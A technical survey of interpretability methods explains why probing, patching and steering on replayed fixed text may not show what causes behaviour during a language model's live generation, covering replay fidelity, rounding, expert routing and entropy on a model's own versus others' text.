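# Recorded activations and live generation: why locating a behaviour on fixed text does not show what causes it

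## Recorded activations, live generation and causal tests

Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by what happens inside the network. Researchers who study language models work mostly with activations, the vectors (lists of numbers) that a model computes at each layer for each piece of text it processes. The easiest way to collect them is to run the model on existing text and store the resulting vectors, which are called *cached activations*. Researchers then use these to infer where a model represents concepts such as honesty or refusal, and sometimes which of its parts produce the related behaviour.

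Such behaviours mostly matter when the model generates its own text. Its output then becomes part of its next input, so a change to its internals can change the text it goes on to process. A conclusion drawn from recordings on fixed text may not hold under these conditions.

### How a transformer writes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector and pass it through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model that interpretability researchers often use, has 80 layers. Each layer adds to the vector, and the running total is called the *residual stream*. Most of the experiments record or edit this stream.

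*Attention heads* and feed-forward blocks do the adding. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. A head compares a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from each position up to that point, turns the matches into weights, and uses them to take a weighted sum of the "value" vectors at those positions. Feed-forward blocks then transform each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

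To generate text, the software runs this computation in a loop. It samples one token from the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it samples a token that ends the reply. A low temperature makes the most likely tokens even more likely to be chosen, top-p sampling excludes the least likely ones, and greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Tokens attend only backwards, so adding a new token doesn't change the keys and values of earlier ones. The software stores these in a *key-value cache* instead of computing them again. Once the software has sampled a token, every later position can attend to it.

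Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to pick the lock on a neighbour's door. The model might give "I" (as in "I can't help with that") a probability of 0.6 as the first token of its reply, and "Sure" a probability of 0.3. The rest of the answer will be very different depending on which of the two is randomly drawn.

### Policy, rollout and replay

The terms "on-policy" and "off-policy" come from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) describes a policy as giving the probability of each action in each state. It calls a method on-policy if it evaluates or improves the policy that makes the decisions, and off-policy if a different policy generated the data.

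For a language model the state is the text so far and the action is the next token or, in an agent, a step such as a tool call. Its *policy* is the set of probabilities that the model, with its sampling settings, gives to each next token or action in a context. The settings belong in the definition. *RealControlBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering methods, takes as its reference the output distribution of a base model together with its decoding procedure; on that reckoning the same weights at two temperatures are two policies. A *rollout* is one continuation that the model samples for itself, token by token, each token becoming input for the next. If x is the prompt and π the policy, a rollout y₁ … yₙ has the probability

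P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Every factor after the first depends on tokens that the model has already sampled.

*On-policy text* is text that the model under study has sampled in the same context and with the same settings. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), which trains models to explain activations in words, uses the term similarly, for text generated by the model being interpreted. *Off-policy text* comes from anywhere else, such as a person, another model, a dataset, or the same model in another context. For example, if a chatbot refuses to answer a question about explosives and a researcher pastes that refusal after a question about bread, the text is off-policy even though the chatbot wrote it.

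People who train models already encounter the difference between fixed text and live generation. In conventional distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) points out that the student conditions on prefixes from a fixed corpus during training, but on its own earlier outputs when in use. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) measures this mismatch in the model's activations. For each training prompt, it takes one greedy completion by the model and one reference completion from a dataset or a teacher, records the model's activations for both at a chosen layer, and subtracts one vector from the other. The result is used to measure how far the activations for the reference text are from those for the model's own text.

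*Replay* means running a model over a fixed text. The model still computes a probability for every possible token at each position, but the text determines which token comes next. In model training this is usually called teacher forcing, which *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes as replacing the model-generated history with the ground-truth one. (It is different from "experience replay" in reinforcement learning, which is the reuse of stored experience in training.) The replayed text can be on-policy, meaning that the same model generated it earlier, or it can come from another source. *REVEAL* (2026) replays transcripts of stronger models at work through a frozen target model, collects the target's activations, and derives a steering direction from them. It then applies that direction during the target's live generation.

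A *prefill* combines the two situations. Someone else writes the start of the model's turn, for instance "Sure, here is how", and the model continues from there by sampling.

### A refusal, observed and altered

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. To build one for refusal, a researcher takes a few hundred requests, some of which the chatbot refuses and some of which it answers, and records the residual stream at the last token of each. The researcher then fits a linear classifier to separate the refused requests from the others and tests it on new requests. A high score shows that the vectors carry information about refusal that a weighted sum can extract. The probe does not change how the model runs, so *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) distinguishes such observational analysis from the manipulation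 of representations.

*Activation patching* intervenes on the model by replacing an activation in one run with the activation from another run and measuring what changes. For example, a researcher runs the chatbot on "How do I oil the lock on my neighbour's door?", stores the output of one attention head, and substitutes it for the same head's output while the chatbot runs on the version with "pick". If "Sure" becomes more likely at the start of the reply, the head's output affects that token in that context. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) also caches the activations on one example, inserts them while the model runs on a second example with a different correct answer, and measures how much performance on the second one drops. Ablation is a cruder variant that sets a component's output to zero or to its average. Repeating the procedure for every head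 or layer produces a *localisation*, a ranking of layers, heads or directions by how strongly they are tied to the behaviour. A localisation is off-policy if it uses off-policy text, and replay-based if it uses any fixed text.

*Steering* adds a vector to activations, or overwrites them, to change behaviour. To get a vector for refusal, researchers commonly subtract the mean activation over answered requests from the mean over refused ones. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tests steering on another behaviour, responses that derail. It scales the difference vector to unit length, multiplies it by a strength α, and adds it to the residual stream at layer 40 at every token position while the model writes. Decoding is greedy, so random sampling does not affect the comparison, and a run with α = 0 is the control. For the chatbot, the researcher would add the refusal vector during replies to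 harmless requests and count how many replies turn into refusals.

Patching and steering are both interventions in the formal sense. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a hard intervention as replacing the mechanism that computes a variable with a constant, while leaving the other mechanisms unchanged. Patching does this with the copied activation as the constant. Additive steering fits the paper's broader category of operations that turn an old mechanism into a new one, because the steered activation still depends on what the layer would have computed.

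The direction that best predicts a behaviour is often not the best one for changing it, and *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives a short algebraic reason. Let Δμ be the difference between the average activations of the two classes, and Σ the covariance of activations within a class, which measures how they vary for unrelated reasons. The best linear probe in the standard setting has the weights Σ⁻¹Δμ. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight on noisy directions, and it can give weight to a dimension whose average is the same in both classes if that dimension helps cancel noise in one whose average differs. But the shift in activations that goes with the behaviour is still Δμ. The two directions are the same if the noise is equal in all directions, but can otherwise be very different.

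*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) tested a probe's direction and the difference of means in Llama 3.1 70B. The probe, at layer 45, perfectly separated two kinds of section heading in the model's work, scoring 1.000 on a 0-to-1 scale. The paper then steered the model with each direction, scaled to equal length, to suppress tool use on 200 held-out mathematics problems. Average tool use was 1.235 with the probe's direction and 0.235 with the difference of means.

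### What a result entitles one to claim

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder to sort out which claims such results support. The ladder rises from associations to the effects of interventions, and then to counterfactuals about a single case. They too use refusal as their example. If a probe succeeds, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because earlier layers may encode some other concept that drives both the activations and the refusal. A successful intervention supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions of the test. It does not show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of jailbreak, the prompts users write to get round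 a refusal.

For generated behaviour the middle rung needs dividing, since the effect of an intervention depends on which outcome one measures. That leaves three claims:

- A readout claim: one can read the property from the activations. In symbols, P(refusal | h) ≠ P(refusal), where h is the recorded vector.
- A fixed-text claim: changing a component changes token probabilities on a given text s. The comparison is between π(y | s) with and without the intervention, and s is the same in both.
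- A generation claim: changing a component changes what the model ends up writing. The comparison is between P(refusal | x) with and without the intervention, where refusal is a property of the finished reply and everything after the prompt x is free to differ.

Anyone who says that a head, layer or direction causes a model to refuse, deceive or call a tool is making the generation claim. The evidence they offer often supports only one of the other claims.

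A readout claim can be true even when the representation it describes has hardly any causal effect. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked in a model's hidden states for traces of its output entropy, the spread of its next-token probabilities. They sorted the states by entropy and averaged within each bin. The averages fell along an orderly curve, so entropy was easy to decode, but steering the model towards points on the curve barely changed its output entropy.

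Fixed-text claims are strongest when the behaviour is a single token. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (2024), for example, examines which components favour "Italy" over "France" as the next token after "Rome is in". With longer outputs, a claim that holds on fixed text may not hold during generation. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) used patching to find the attention heads that the multimodal model Gemma-4-26B depends on to choose a relational match. With the three strongest heads set to zero, the accuracy of the model's direct answers fell to chance. With the same heads still at zero, accuracy returned to 100% when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. The heads do cause the direct answer, but a researcher who measured only direct answers would have wrongly concluded that the task requires them, because the model can reach the answer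 another way when it writes out its reasoning.

Testing a claim about generation requires an *on-policy causal test*, in which one intervenes while the model writes its own continuation and compares the outcomes with those of rollouts without the intervention. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) does this with patching. It takes a correct run and a hallucinated run of the same prompt, copies the residual stream at one layer and one step from one run into the other, and lets generation continue. The baseline is how often the model answers correctly when it samples again without a patch.

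The result of a causal test also depends on where the intervention starts. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) distinguishes steering that alters the trajectory from the first generated token from an evaluation that starts at a fixed prefix and compares success within the same continuation budget. Steering throughout generation, with a direction chosen for building a training signal, cut one 8-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on four mathematics benchmarks from 67.6% to 25.6%. Qwen3-4B's score barely changed under much weaker steering (62.3% and 62.4%). Neither model's results can substitute for a fixed-prefix evaluation.

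### Two uses of "on-policy"

The phrase "on-policy intervention" has two different meanings in this literature. Some authors mean that the intervention happens during generation, so the model continues from its consequences. Others mean that the model would plausibly have written the inserted material. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), a study of edits to models' written reasoning, uses the second meaning. It calls an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced the new text from the reasoning before it, and off-policy if the sentence is handwritten or comes from a different context. The on-policy edits are obtained by resampling. An off-policy edit can still be followed by live generation, as it is in the paper's experiments.

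Steering can meet the timing requirement but fail the plausibility requirement. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared steering vectors with the natural change in activations when a prompt demonstrates a task properly instead of with shuffled examples. The vectors that worked were 77 times as large as the median natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times as large in a Llama model. When scaled down to natural size, they had little effect. A model steered with a vector that large at every step of a rollout still writes its own continuation, but from an internal state that ordinary text may never produce.

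An *in-distribution intervention* puts the model in a state, or gives it text, that it could plausibly have produced by itself. An experiment can meet this condition without being an on-policy causal test, and vice versa. For example, if a researcher inserts a sentence the model wrote into a transcript and then measures only the probability of the next token, the intervention is in-distribution, but the experiment does not test what the model would go on to write.

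## When re-running a transcript reproduces the original activations

Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to pick a neighbour's lock. A researcher saves the conversation, runs the chatbot on it the next day and records the activations. These are identical to the activations the network computed while writing the refusal if the weights and full token sequence are the same, neither run includes an intervention, and the arithmetic is exact.

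This limits the problem with recordings considerably. A careful replay of the model's own transcript is good evidence of what happened inside the network at the time. Recordings mislead when one of the conditions fails, or when a researcher averages over texts that the model would rarely write. (Interventions are a separate matter, because they can change the text itself.)

### Why the vectors match

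Let s₁ … sₙ be the full sequence, prompt and reply together, and let h(t, l) be the residual stream at position t after layer l. The starting vector h(t, 0) depends only on the token sₜ and its position. Each later layer computes

h(t, l) = F_l( h(1, l−1), …, h(t, l−1) )

where F_l stands for the layer's attention heads and feed-forward block. Nothing after position t appears on the right-hand side, because tokens attend only backwards. *Prepacking* (2024), a paper on faster inference, describes the mask that enforces this.

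The proof that replay matches generation goes through the positions in order and, at each position, through the layers from the bottom up. Assume that the two runs agree at every layer for all positions before t, which holds trivially for the first position. At position t both runs look up the same token, so they agree at layer 0. If they agree up to layer l−1, then layer l receives the same vector at position t in both runs. It also needs the keys and values of earlier positions, which the live run reads from its cache and the replay recomputes. Both derive them from equal vectors with the same weights, so the outputs of layer l are equal. The argument repeats up to the top layer and then at the next position. *SARATHI* (2023), another paper on inference speed, notes that the software generates a token with the same operations it uses to process the prompt, applied to one token at a time.

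The temperature and the random seed affect which token comes next, but this argument doesn't depend on them, because once a token is in the sequence, no layer receives any information about how it got there. So if a model can recognise its own writing, it must do so from the text.

A match between recorded and replayed activations does not show that the model wrote the text. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) developed ways for customers to check that a company is running the model it advertises. One way is to replay the company's output and compare activations. They point out that a match shows only that the activations belong to the text. A dishonest company could write the text by hand, run the model over it and pass the test perfectly.

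### Changes to the input

If a person wrote the refusal, replaying the transcript still gives the correct activations for that text, but there are no original activations to reproduce because the model never generated it.

Re-running a transcript through a different checkpoint (another saved version of the weights) does not reproduce the original activations, even when both versions would write the same reply. This includes running a fine-tuned model's transcripts through its base model. Engineers who use reinforcement learning often encounter a milder mismatch, since their rollouts may come from slightly older weights than the ones they are updating.

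Missing context is easier to overlook. Every token of a reply can attend to the system prompt, so leaving the prompt out can change the activations throughout the reply. Leaving out the chat template (the markers that separate speakers' turns), hidden reasoning or tool messages can also change the activations. Each omission can affect only the activations after the missing text.

With agents, even a complete log can give the wrong input. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, trained a 122-billion-parameter model to work in a Linux terminal, with 300 or more tool calls in the longest tasks. They found that ordinary software altered the token sequence between turns in several ways:

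- Converting tokens to text and back doesn't always return the same tokens. If the model writes "unlock" as "un" and "lock", for example, the software may encode it as a single token the next time.
- The chat template removed earlier reasoning when it rebuilt the conversation.
- Tool calls came back with different whitespace.

A single changed token can alter the activations at its own position and at every later one. Yang and colleagues therefore passed token IDs between turns instead of text. In an audit of 1,402 samples, they found no altered tokens among those the model had generated and was training on.

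If the chat template removes the first turn's reasoning before the second turn begins, the model writes the second turn without that reasoning in its context. Replaying the full log then includes reasoning that the model didn't have when it wrote the second turn. No single sequence reproduces both turns, so the researcher has to save the exact input to each turn and replay the turns separately.

A replay also fails to reproduce the original activations if steering was on during generation but is off during the replay. Suppose a researcher adds a refusal vector at layer 40 for only the first ten tokens of a reply. A replay without the vector matches the original below layer 40, because those layers never receive the steered activations. It differs from layer 40 upwards at the ten steered positions, and above layer 40 for the rest of the reply, because later tokens attend to keys and values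 computed from steered activations. To reproduce the original, the researcher has to add the same vector at the same layer and positions during the replay.

### Rounding errors

Real computers never fully meet the condition of exact arithmetic because they store numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the example that (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

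The order depends on the *kernels*, the small programs that carry out each operation on a graphics processor. Many kernels change the order depending on the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. The same batch gives the same result every time, but a user can't control how busy the server is, so identical requests can receive different replies.

Replay and generation also tend to add the same terms in different orders. When a model generates, it computes attention for one new token over a long cache, and fast kernels split that sum between many processor cores. Replay processes all the tokens at once, so it has less need to split the sum. Some software also processes cached and new tokens in separate blocks. With blocks of 32 tokens, 80 cached and 48 new tokens take five blocks, while 128 new tokens take four.

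Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B for 1,000 replies to "Tell me about Richard Feynman", using greedy decoding, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With kernels that compute in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 were identical. In a separate experiment, the company made its generation and training software agree to the last bit, and the two then assigned exactly the same probabilities. An exact replay is therefore possible in practice, but it is slower. One test took 26 seconds with the usual kernels and 42 with the improved version of the new ones.

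In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) had three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters answer mathematics problems in 16-bit arithmetic, with and without a key-value cache. The cached and uncached outputs differed in every case, even under greedy decoding. The token differences disappeared in 32-bit arithmetic, which is good evidence that limited precision caused them. But the cached runs were also more accurate in eight of nine conditions, and there is no obvious reason why rounding errors would favour correct answers. Other researchers still need to confirm the size of the effect.

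Chodavarapu and Xu also copied residual-stream activations between the cached and uncached runs, but this recovered a median of less than 1% of the divergence. They conclude that the errors are in the stored keys and values. Patching the residual stream at the current position doesn't correct the keys and values already cached for earlier positions.

Some servers store the cache at lower precision to save memory, so the model attends to rounded keys and values while it writes but to more precise ones in an ordinary replay. Karvonen and colleagues can detect this from the text alone. They give the generating software and the trusted checking software the same random seed, so both add the same noise when choosing a token, and then check whether each token in the text is the one the trusted software would have chosen. When the server uses the promised settings, more than 98% of tokens match.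 For Llama 3.1 8B, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect an 8-bit cache, or a temperature of 1.1 instead of the promised 1.0. Researchers who control their own sampling could use the same test on their replays.

### Expert routing

The mismatch is larger in *mixture-of-experts* models. Their feed-forward blocks contain many smaller networks, called experts, and a router selects the few with the highest scores for each token. The model that Yang and colleagues trained uses 8 of 256 experts at each of 48 layers. When two experts' scores are nearly tied, a tiny rounding error can change which one the router selects, and the token then passes through different weights. *Dense* models have no router, so rounding errors cannot change which weights a token passes through.

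In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang, a program for fast generation. They then replayed the answers with the same weights in Megatron, a program for training. About 10% of the routers selected different experts in the replay, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the two sets of token probabilities, which measures how much they differ, was 0.0015, compared with 0.00064 for the dense model Qwen3-8B. When the replay used the experts recorded during generation, the divergence for Qwen3-30B-A3B fell to 0.00075. Routing therefore explains most of the difference in divergence between the two models.

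Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, used a set-up closer to interpretability work. They replayed text in Hugging Face Transformers, a library researchers often use to record activations, and compared it with vLLM, a program for fast generation. Across 6,000 positions in a Qwen1.5 mixture-of-experts model, the selected experts differed between the two programs in an average of 3.69 of 24 layers. They matched at every layer for only 8.0% of positions. In this test vLLM processed each prefix in one pass, as a replay does, so the mismatch came from the difference in software, not from generating token by token.

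The log-probabilities of the most likely next tokens also differed between the programs, with a standard deviation of 0.336, compared with 0.079 for a dense model. Even at positions where all 24 layers had selected the same experts, the standard deviation was 0.240. Earlier tokens probably explain part of this, because the current token attends to them and they may have gone through different experts. If so, fixing the experts only at the token a researcher wants to study is not enough.

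How much this matters depends on the claim. The average difference in log-probability was only −0.0036, about 1% of the standard deviation, so the errors mostly cancel. If activations behave similarly, an average over thousands of tokens should hardly change. A claim that a particular expert processed a particular token is much less secure, and matching token probabilities cannot support it. *Router Drift Control* (2026) points out that if two experts produce the same output for some input, swapping them leaves the token probabilities unchanged, even though different weights computed that output.

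The remedy is to record which experts are selected during generation and use the same ones in the replay. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a set of training tools, can have SGLang return these selections along with the tokens. According to Yang and colleagues, they take up about 1.5 kilobytes per token, or 48 megabytes for a transcript of 33,000 tokens. In *Relax* (2026), which describes another training system, reusing the selections reduced the log-probability mismatch by about 38% on Qwen3-30B-A3B.

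The record of selected experts should come from the software that generated the text. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) compares two versions of the method. One uses the experts that the training software selects under the older weights, which addresses the change of checkpoint but not the difference between the training and generation software. The other uses the experts selected during generation, which addresses both. The change of checkpoint matters because the same text can be routed to different experts under old and new weights (*PR2*, 2026). Karvonen and colleagues also mention that on some servers each expert can take only a limited number of tokens, so the experts a token gets can depend on other people's requests.

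Reusing the experts doesn't remove ordinary rounding errors. One useful check on what remains, described in the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), is to plot the probability that one program gives each token against the probability from the other. If the programs agree, the points lie along the diagonal. For ZAYA1-8B, the points were widely scattered at first, but moved close to the diagonal after the developers reused the experts and raised the precision of certain operations.

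### The same network with different averages

Researchers usually average activations over many transcripts, and this average can differ from the live model's average even when every replay reproduces the original activations exactly.

Cen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap in LLMs by Leveraging Self-Generated Tokens*, use separate symbols for the continuation in a dataset and the one a model generates. The same distinction gives two averages. For a prompt x, let h(x, y) be the activation of interest when the reply is y, and let D(y | x) be the share of reply y in the dataset. Then

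μ_data = Σ D(y | x) · h(x, y)

μ_policy = Σ π(y | x) · h(x, y)

The network enters only through h, which is the same in both lines. The averages differ because the replies have different weights.

Suppose that, for the lock question, the activation along some direction is 5 when the reply is a refusal and 1 when it is an answer. If 20% of the replies in a dataset are refusals, the average is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. If the chatbot itself refuses 70% of the time, its average is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8. A researcher who wants to neutralise the direction by setting it to its dataset average would choose 1.8, which is a large shift from the live model's average towards the value for answering.

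The difference of means between refusals and answers is safer, because it is 5 − 1 = 4 whatever the proportion of each. But it can still go wrong if the refusals differ. If people wrote the refusals in the dataset in a style that gives an activation of 3, the difference is only 2, even though the network hasn't changed.

Differences of this kind can be large in real models. Asvin G. and Lindsey ran one chat model on conversations in a fixed format and varied only whether the model itself or a smaller Qwen model had written the assistant's turns. They averaged the layer-21 activations within bins, as in their work on output entropy. The averages for the two kinds of text varied along almost entirely different directions. The weights were the same throughout, so the difference must come from the text.

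Sampling from the right model doesn't guarantee the right average either, if the researcher keeps only some of the transcripts. Let a(y) be the probability of keeping reply y. The average over the kept replies is

μ_kept = μ_policy + Cov(a, h) / E[a]

where the covariance and the expectation are over the model's own replies. The average shifts whenever the chance of keeping a reply is correlated with the activation. If a researcher drops short replies, and so keeps 20% of the chatbot's refusals and 90% of its answers, refusals fall from 70% to 34% of the collection. The average falls from 3.8 to 2.4, although the chatbot wrote every reply.

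This kind of selection can happen for practical reasons. To save time, Yang and colleagues started 560 attempts at each training step, kept the first 512 to finish and cancelled the others. They acknowledge that this creates a mild bias against the longest attempts. However, their software aborts when an expert record is missing, because silently dropping the sample would leave only those for which recording had worked.

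### How to check a replay

For most of these changes, the check depends on information that the researcher has to save at the time of generation.

| What changed | Is replay still exact? | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Only the sampling seed or temperature is unknown | Yes, if the tokens are the same | Compare token identifiers |
| Order of additions (batch size, cache, software) | Nearly; exact only if the kernels use the same order | Compare log-probabilities with those saved during generation; repeat in 32-bit arithmetic |
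| Cache stored at lower precision | No, unless the replay rounds in the same way | Read the server's settings; use the shared-seed test of Karvonen and colleagues |
| Experts selected | No, at the affected layers and often beyond them | Save the selected experts and compare them directly; matching probabilities are not enough |
| Text decoded and encoded again | Not from the first changed token onwards | Compare token identifiers, not text |
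| System prompt, template, reasoning or tool message missing | Not after the missing piece | Save the exact input to every turn |
| Checkpoint | No | Compare the weight files |
| Steering on during generation, off during replay | Only below the steered layer or before the first steered token | Save the vector, strength, layer and positions, and apply them again |
| Another author's text | Correct for that text, but there is no original to reproduce | Record who or what produced each token |
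| Dataset replies in place of the model's own | Each replay can be exact while the average is wrong | Sample replies to the same prompts and compare the averages, class by class |
| Only some transcripts kept | Each replay can be exact while the average is wrong | Keep the rejected transcripts and compare the averages with and without them |

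## How models process their own text and text written for them

Even an exact replay of text the model did not write can record the model in a state it would rarely reach by itself. How much this matters depends on whether models process such text differently from their own. Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for this difference in several families of chat models.

Their main measure is output entropy. If a model gives the possible next tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, then the entropy of the prediction, and the surprise of the token w that actually comes next, are

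H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

S = −log p(w)

With natural logarithms, both are in nats. Entropy is 0 when one token is certain, and log n when n tokens are equally likely.

### Lower entropy on the model's own text

In the main comparison, five instruct models (models trained to follow instructions in a chat) answered the same 20 open-ended questions, such as how vaccines work or what causes earthquakes. The researchers compared each model's output entropy on its own answers with its entropy on the other models' answers, in three formats. Entropy was lower on the model's own text. Because the questions were the same, a difference in subject can't explain the gap.

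The gap between on-policy and off-policy entropy grew with model size, from about zero at 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at 70 billion. According to the paper's abstract, on-policy entropy is three to four times lower across model families and sizes, but that doesn't fit the near-zero gap in the smallest model. The effect was concentrated in the assistant's turns. It was strongest when the model wrote as its default assistant persona and weaker when a system prompt gave it another character.

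To see where the effect comes from, Asvin G. and Lindsey followed OLMo-3, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from successive stages of training. Two stages were enough to produce some of it: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example replies, and direct preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse replies. This is odd, because both methods train on off-policy text. The researchers suggest a feedback loop in which training makes the model more confident in chat replies, so its replies contain fewer surprising tokens, which makes its next prediction more confident still. They describe this explanation as incomplete.

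A much larger difference in the same paper is less informative about authorship, because the chat replies and web pages it compares also differ in subject, style and format. Median output entropy was 0.02 nats in chat and 1.74 nats on web text. An entropy of 0.02 nats is roughly what a model has when it gives one token a probability of 99.7% and another 0.3%, and 1.74 nats is equivalent to an even choice between almost six tokens.

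### The part that surprise explains

The simplest explanation for the gap is that a model finds other authors' words less predictable, and that an unexpected word makes it less certain about what follows. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured this in Llama 3.1 70B. They took a fixed context, recorded the entropy H of the model's prediction, appended one token and recorded the entropy H′ of the next prediction. They repeated this with 20 tokens for each context, from the most likely to much less likely ones. The result was close to a straight line:

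(H′ − H) / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

The slope a was similar for the instruct model in a chat, the instruct model on web text, and the base model (the version before chat training) on web text.

When a model samples its own tokens at temperature 1, it picks token w with probability p(w), and that token's surprise is −log p(w). The average surprise is therefore H, and the first term on the right averages to zero. If another author chooses the tokens with probabilities q, the average surprise is −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ, which is usually higher. For example, if the model gives one token probability 0.9 and another 0.1, H is 0.33. If an author uses each token half the time, the average surprise is 1.20 and the term (S − H)/H averages 2.7. Another author's text can raise the model's entropy in this way without the model detecting anything about who wrote it.

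The base model behaved as this account predicts. When it continued web text at temperature 1, its entropy stayed roughly level. At lower temperatures it kept sampling unsurprising tokens, and its entropy fell as they accumulated.

Surprise doesn't explain everything. β was close to zero in the two web conditions but strongly negative in chat, so entropy in a chat reply falls even when a token is exactly as surprising as expected. Position could explain some of this. The researchers took the chat measurements at the end of the prompt, just before the reply starts, and the first words of a reply may narrow down what follows more than a word in the middle of a web page does.

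### Different directions for the same quantity

The difference also shows up inside the network. Asvin G. and Lindsey computed their binned averages of hidden states for eight quantities related to entropy and surprise, and compared the directions in which the averages moved as each quantity rose. A cosine of 1 means that two sets of averages move in the same direction, and a cosine of 0 means that they move at right angles.

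On web text, the instruct model mostly kept its base model's directions, with cosines between 0.33 and 0.74 for seven of the eight quantities. On the instruct model's own chat replies, the cosines with those directions ranged from −0.06 to −0.38. Chat format, which the web text lacked, did not cause this change. In the control described earlier, which changed only the author of the assistant's turns, the directions for entropy and surprise were still nearly orthogonal.

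But the control can't separate the effect of authorship from the effects of other differences between the model's writing and the smaller Qwen model's. A small model's replies are likely to be simpler and contain more mistakes. The distinction hardly matters to anyone who works with recordings, because off-policy text nearly always differs from the model's own text in such ways.

Suppose that u is the direction (a vector of length 1) along which activations move with surprise on someone else's text, and v is the corresponding direction on the model's own text. If surprise shifts an on-policy activation by s along v, then a reading along u picks up only

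u · (s v) = s cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two directions. With a cosine of 0.1, the reading contains a tenth of the signal, while the noise along u may be as large as ever. A direction can therefore work very well on the text that produced it and be almost useless for monitoring the model as it writes. Steering has the same problem in reverse, since a push along u moves the activation by only a tenth as much along v.

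However, the arrangement of the averages changed much less than their direction. The researchers compared arrangements using centred kernel alignment, a score that ignores rotation and equals 1 when two sets of points have the same internal structure. For six of the eight quantities, the score between the base model on web text and the instruct model on its own replies was at least 0.79. The curve seems to keep its shape but rotate. If so, a researcher could recover the right direction by estimating it again on the model's own text. The experiment covers only entropy and surprise, so it doesn't show whether directions for refusal or honesty rotate in the same way.

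### Steering along entropy and along surprise

Estimating a direction on the right text does not show that it causes the behaviour. In the steering test mentioned earlier, where entropy was easy to decode but hard to change, Asvin G. and Lindsey used averages from the instruct model's own replies. They steered the model towards each of 20 entropy averages, at layers 4 to 20, by one and a half times the distance between that average and the overall mean. The averages covered a range of 0.93 nats, so the model's output entropy should have changed by about that much if the direction controlled it. It changed by 0.04 nats in eight chat contexts and 0.06 nats in eight passages of web text.

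Steering along surprise did change output entropy. Moving activations toward the high-surprise averages raised it and moving them toward the low-surprise averages lowered it, by roughly as much as the surprise value itself changed. This fits the straight-line relationship, in which the surprise of the latest token drives the entropy of the next prediction. The two tests don't match perfectly, because surprise steering covered 40 layers and entropy steering only 17. But surprise steering was weaker at each layer, since the researchers moved the activations only halfway to each surprise average.

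In the entropy test, the researchers replayed fixed chat and web contexts and measured the next prediction, so the result is evidence only against a claim about fixed text. Nobody had the model write several hundred tokens under entropy steering to see whether small changes add up. The surprise test has the same limitation because it also measured the next prediction in given contexts.

### A topic chosen before the first token

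Surprise depends on the tokens a model has already received, but the topic it will write about may also be settled in advance. Asvin G. and Lindsey tested this with eight pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair leaves the topic open, such as a request to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. The other names a topic, such as haggis. They sampled 50 replies to each open prompt. In all eight domains, the instruct model repeated its most common topic more often than the base model did, and its replies covered fewer topics overall.

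A narrow range of topics doesn't prove that the model chooses before the first token. A model that chose its topic midway through the first sentence, but nearly always chose the same one, would produce the same counts. In a better test, the researchers cut the model's own greedy answer to the specific prompt to a few words, such as "Haggis is", and placed them at the start of the reply to either the specific prompt or the open one. The words and their author are the same in both cases, but the prefill is on-policy after the request to describe haggis and off-policy after the request to think of a food. The model continued the reply ten times in each condition, and the researchers averaged its entropy over tokens 6 to 300.

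The paper reports this result inconsistently. In the body text of section 3.2, the instruct model's entropy is higher in the on-policy condition, but in the figure caption it is higher in the off-policy condition, in every domain. The caption is almost certainly right, because the section's heading, the abstract and the discussion all describe a rise in entropy when a prefill departs from the planned topic. The authors' explanation for the base model also fits only the caption. They report the reverse pattern for that model, and suggest that a specific prefill narrows the wide range of replies possible after the open prompt, which would lower entropy.

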